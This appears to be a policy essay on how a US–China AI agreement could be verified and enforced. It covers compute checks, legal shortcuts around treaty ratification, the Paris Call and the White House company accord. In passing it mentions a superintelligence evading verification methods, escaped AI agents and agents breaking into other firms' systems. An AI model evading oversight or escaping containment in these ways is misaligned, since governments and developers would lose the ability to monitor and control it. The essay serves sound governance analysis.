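Checks that cover only declared chips would miss a secret data centre. Scher considers this the hardest problem for a ban on research. The best answer is to combine methods, so that a secret project has to avoid suspicion over its chip purchases, electricity use, spending and staff all at once. Controlling the chip factories would also stop a hidden stock of chips from growing much after the deal began. These methods would not reveal every small site, so an agreement has to survive some undetected cheating.

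More efficient algorithms would make small sites more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once people can train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's computers, countries could no longer rely on checking each other. One reader replied in the discussion of *AI 2040* that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, but gave no source. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important advances help large models more than small ones. So a secret group with few chips would probably progress slowly. Even so, the limits would have to get stricter over time, or the agreement would have to achieve its purpose before the limits stopped working.

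Better AI could also threaten the checks directly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that their verification methods would withstand a superintelligence trying to evade them.

### Secrets and false alarms

Coe and Vaynman's warning that inspections can expose too much applies strongly to AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) says that, ideally, a country could prove it is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets.

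The system of hashes is an attempt at this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a related Oxford paper, adds a device to stop information from leaking through hidden signals in the network traffic. Neither country would have to trust a processor that the other had made. Governments could also keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors would have less to see. Friedman objects that both countries would still have to trust the original declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. They would, but a country does not have to trust any one of these completely if it can compare them with what its satellites and informants reveal.

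Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Governments might therefore be able to verify a limit on training long before they could verify the understanding Bessent described on military decisions.

Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms, because a hash mismatch could come from a software fault or a damaged memory chip rather than cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that cheaters will have an easy excuse if governments dismiss every mismatch as a fault, and that the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as cheating. Both countries would need to test the equipment together and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. This work is hard to rush because engineers learn which faults are common only by running the system.

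### What could be ready in a year

About a year after the United States and China committed, they could plausibly have registers, chip counts, inspectors in factories, satellite monitoring, limits on connections between chips, and whistleblower protection. They probably could not have secure location checks, tamper-proof monitors on most chips, or a trusted way to repeat each other's computations on a large scale. Reliable tests of what a model can do might take even longer.

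The early methods would be good enough to check compliance with a halt to very large training runs at known data centres, but not with the MIRI draft's much lower ceiling, its ban on research, or the detailed limits Plan A would introduce after its first six-month stop. Inspectors with full access to code could fill some of the gaps, but that is the access governments are least likely to grant.

Even one year may be too long. Neither country has committed itself, and if both did so in January 2027, the first checks would be working in about January 2028. That would be in time if AI research became fully automated at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median estimate in July, but too late if that happened in 2027, as his group has more recently forecast.

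### Work that does not need a treaty

Engineers have started building some of the tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot system for repeating computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds this equipment and would profit from demand for it, but the pilots are still useful evidence that the work is at an early stage, far from covering 99 percent of the world's AI compute.

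The field is also small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on preparing these methods, attended by about forty people from companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations. For comparison, Scher and Thiergart define a method of medium difficulty as one that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year, and introducing many of the methods would take thousands of people.

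The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government's AI testing centre and industry set up a consortium to develop verification tools. The consortium would provide test sites, offer prizes and build one data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes, and intelligence agencies would improve their ability to monitor other countries' compute without those countries' help.

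Harack argues that early research can make a later agreement easier to reach by lowering the cost of verification and the risk of exposing secrets. The United States could also register its own chips and protect whistleblowers under domestic law. It would then have working procedures to show Chinese negotiators, and would know more about its own industry even if the negotiations failed.

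## What could take effect sooner than a ratified treaty

Inspectors could start basic checks about a year after the United States and China committed to them, so ratifying a treaty might take longer than preparing the checks. Governments have several ways to skip or postpone ratification, but these save less time than they seem to, because states have usually spent longer negotiating a treaty than ratifying it.

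Whether a treaty is needed depends partly on what "treaty" means. American law uses the word only for agreements that go to the Senate, but an agreement made without the Senate can still bind the United States under international law.

### Legal shortcuts

An American president can make an executive agreement without the Senate's consent if presidential powers and existing laws are enough to carry it out. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Such an agreement can take effect on signature, but a president can leave it just as easily, and Donald Trump has twice withdrawn the United States from Paris.

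A bigger difficulty with AI is that a president probably couldn't promise to limit training inside the United States without a new law, although the Commerce Department was able to cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. The president could ask Congress to approve the agreement by simple majorities in both houses. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with an interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. It took effect just over four months after signature, though the talks had taken two and a half years.

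States can also apply a treaty provisionally, following it before it enters into force. The United States and seven other countries began doing this with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in January 1948. The agreement never entered into force, yet it governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. If states provisionally applied an AI treaty, inspectors could enter data centres while legislatures were still debating it. But under the trade agreement, governments could keep older laws that conflicted with many of its rules. A state can also normally stop applying a treaty provisionally by telling the others that it does not intend to join.

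A third method is to agree on a framework treaty and add strict rules later in protocols, as governments did for the ozone layer. States still have to ratify the framework and usually each protocol, so this is the slowest of the shortcuts. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers is worth copying. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt tighter limits by a two-thirds vote. The new limits bind every party six months after official notice, with no further ratification.

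A ceiling on compute would need frequent changes of this kind. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that training may be getting at least ten times as efficient each year, compared with the threefold gain that Scher and colleagues cite. At the higher rate, developers could get about three times as much out of the same compute by the end of the six months' notice. The United States and China would also be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on the ceiling.

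The fastest way to bind every country is a Security Council resolution like Resolution 1540, which covers weapons of mass destruction. President George W. Bush asked for one in September 2003, and the Council adopted it in April 2004. It requires governments to pass and enforce laws against dangerous activity by non-state groups. AI companies are non-state groups, so a similar resolution could oblige every government to license any frontier developer on its territory.

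However, Resolution 1540 relies on governments to report on themselves, and two years after its adoption about a third of UN members had not submitted a first report. The United States and China could each veto a similar resolution on AI, so it would be more useful for extending a deal between them to other countries, including those where companies might move to escape it, than for reaching that deal.

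### A coalition with chips and markets to offer

A group of governments can pressure outsiders without binding them, by making access to something valuable depend on common standards. The EU's AI Act already does this for one market. Developers of the most powerful models, wherever they are based, must assess and reduce systemic risks if they want to sell there. The Act does not cover a model that a company uses only in its own American or Chinese laboratories.

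Chips give a coalition more power over development itself. According to IFP, the United States can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but has only about ten times as much available to use. China closes much of the gap through approved purchases, smuggling, chips that foreign factories make for suspected front companies, and cloud services. The White House says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it used through the cloud.

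A coalition could offer legal access to chips in exchange for inspections and safety tests, but none does so yet. American controls restrict China's access regardless of which safety rules its developers follow, so the controls give those developers no reason to adopt better ones. IFP supports a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, and expects the checks to allow more sales to allies. This is closer to an exchange of that kind, but so far it addresses only smuggling.

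IFP wants tighter controls partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. It thinks that, in the best case, tighter controls and measures against copying could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. The extra time would be valuable, but China would have less reason to comply with a deal that preserved such a lead.

Allies may also hesitate. After the lunch in Évian where AI executives backed a US-led coalition, a source told CNBC that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had agreed that Washington could take the lead on standards. But PYMNTS noted that Canada and Europe were both trying to rely less on American technology.

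### The Paris Call

Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, attaches no such conditions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that six countries and ten companies signed at first. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States did not sign, although Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

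The signatories made several promises:

- Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks.
- Developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
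- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks.

The third promise covers work that the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts. A company that kept it would be better able to stop a dangerous model before release. But the declaration doesn't specify when a company must use the shutdown mechanism, and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It requires outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Companies also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in countries without such standards.

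CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration's French and Dutch texts include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the version published by Canada's Prime Minister, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits it from the same sentence.

### The White House accord

Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, Trump had signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised to put internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies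 were already doing some of this or had promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it.

The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to have a team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no set date for finishing their work.

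If the companies keep to these dates, they will have working arrangements about four months after signing, which is far faster than any treaty with inspections. But each company will set its own minimum standards, so a company with weak rules could still pass its audit. A company could also drop its promises, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped the core pledge of its safety policy.

Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. No Chinese developer signed either, but Chinese companies did sign the voluntary pledges in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Such pledges can therefore cover companies in both the United States and China even without an agreement between the two governments.

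### Institutes, warnings and preparation for a deal

IFP advises the US and China to use their official dialogue to prepare, and cites the Seoul pledges as a precedent. The two governments would develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. They would also discuss which verification tools they might use, and whether to inspect each other directly or rely on a third party.

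The guidelines could apply only once a company crosses a set threshold. IFP suggests identifying in advance which automated research is likely to be dangerous, and at what point. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to serving customers. Governments could agree on this without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. They would still need to take their own measurements rather than rely on companies' announcements, because Anthropic may have taken nearly four months to announce that it had crossed a similar threshold.

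Other countries matter because American and Chinese developers both use data centres there, and they can help through their national AI institutes, which already cooperate in an international network. IFP wants the network to work with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's, on common guidelines and verification methods. The institutes can start this work without new laws, but they generally depend on developers for access to unreleased models. IFP also thinks the American testing centre needs at least $84 million a year.

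Incident channels can also start quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the hotline was working ten weeks later. The US–China channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it can only pass on what governments know, so companies must first report incidents to their own governments. In October, the Super Intelligence Force told American AI companies to do this, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

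### Which routes could be in time

A route is in time only if the states that host frontier development have accepted binding duties, and checks are working, before the danger arises. The table applies this test to each route. The starting times are rough estimates and exclude the time needed to negotiate a text.

| Route | Possible start | Whom it would bind | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
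| Executive agreement | On signature, or after months if Congress must act | The United States and China, if both agree | Basic checks need about another year; a later president could leave |
| Provisional application | On signature | States that agree to it | Same wait for checks; existing national law may get in the way |
| Framework and protocols | Framework in one or two years, strict limits later | States that ratify | Probably too late if AI automates its own research by 2028 |
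| Security Council resolution | On adoption | All UN members | Either country can veto it; 1540 has no inspectors |
| Coalition standards | Months to two years | Companies under members' laws | No duties for China if it stays outside |
| AI institutes | Now | Nobody | No duties, and limited access to models |
| Incident channels | Weeks or months | Governments, if they make reporting a duty | No limits on development |
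| Company commitments | Weeks or months | Nobody, unless written into contracts or law | Companies can change their promises |

An executive agreement between the United States and China has the best chance of being adopted, and it might be applied provisionally. Its terms would have to be simple enough for inspectors to check in the first year, such as a halt to very large training runs at known data centres. It could still come too late if the earliest forecasts are right.

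Routes outside treaty law can reduce misuse even with partial coverage, and some would prepare governments to verify compliance with a later agreement, but none is enough by itself.

### Whether partial steps help or hinder a treaty

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that the White House accord was "a start" and that the companies would do more. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

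Voluntary commitments have become binding rules before. After Chernobyl, governments turned voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents into a binding convention. In Seoul, AI companies promised to publish their safety policies, and the following year California required large frontier developers to do so by law. The pledge may not have caused the law, but legislators could ask for something companies had already agreed was possible.

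Critics fear that voluntary steps will make governments feel less need for binding ones. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" the same day he promised not to limit AI development. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks. Some supporters may not want the accord to lead to law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation.

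The 1963 partial test ban is the critics' best historical example, because once most of the fallout had ended, governments took another 33 years to agree on a full ban. But earlier talks had stalled over inspections, so governments might have ended up with nothing if they had held out for a full ban. Similarly, Trump was not offering a treaty in September, so it is hard to see what the companies gave up by signing the weaker accord.

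So far the pressure has not eased much. Amodei asked for stricter laws in November than he had in June, and Guterres made his proposal after both the accord and the Paris Call. But ten weeks is too short to tell whether the pressure will last, and it would be harder to sustain through a long period without incidents.

Interim steps are most likely to weaken support for a treaty when they remove the visible harm but leave the larger danger in place. For example, better containment could stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems while developers kept automating their research in private. Governments should still want better containment, but they could pair it with a fixed date for deciding on binding limits. Verification research is much less likely to weaken support, because an unfinished inspection device won't make people feel safe.
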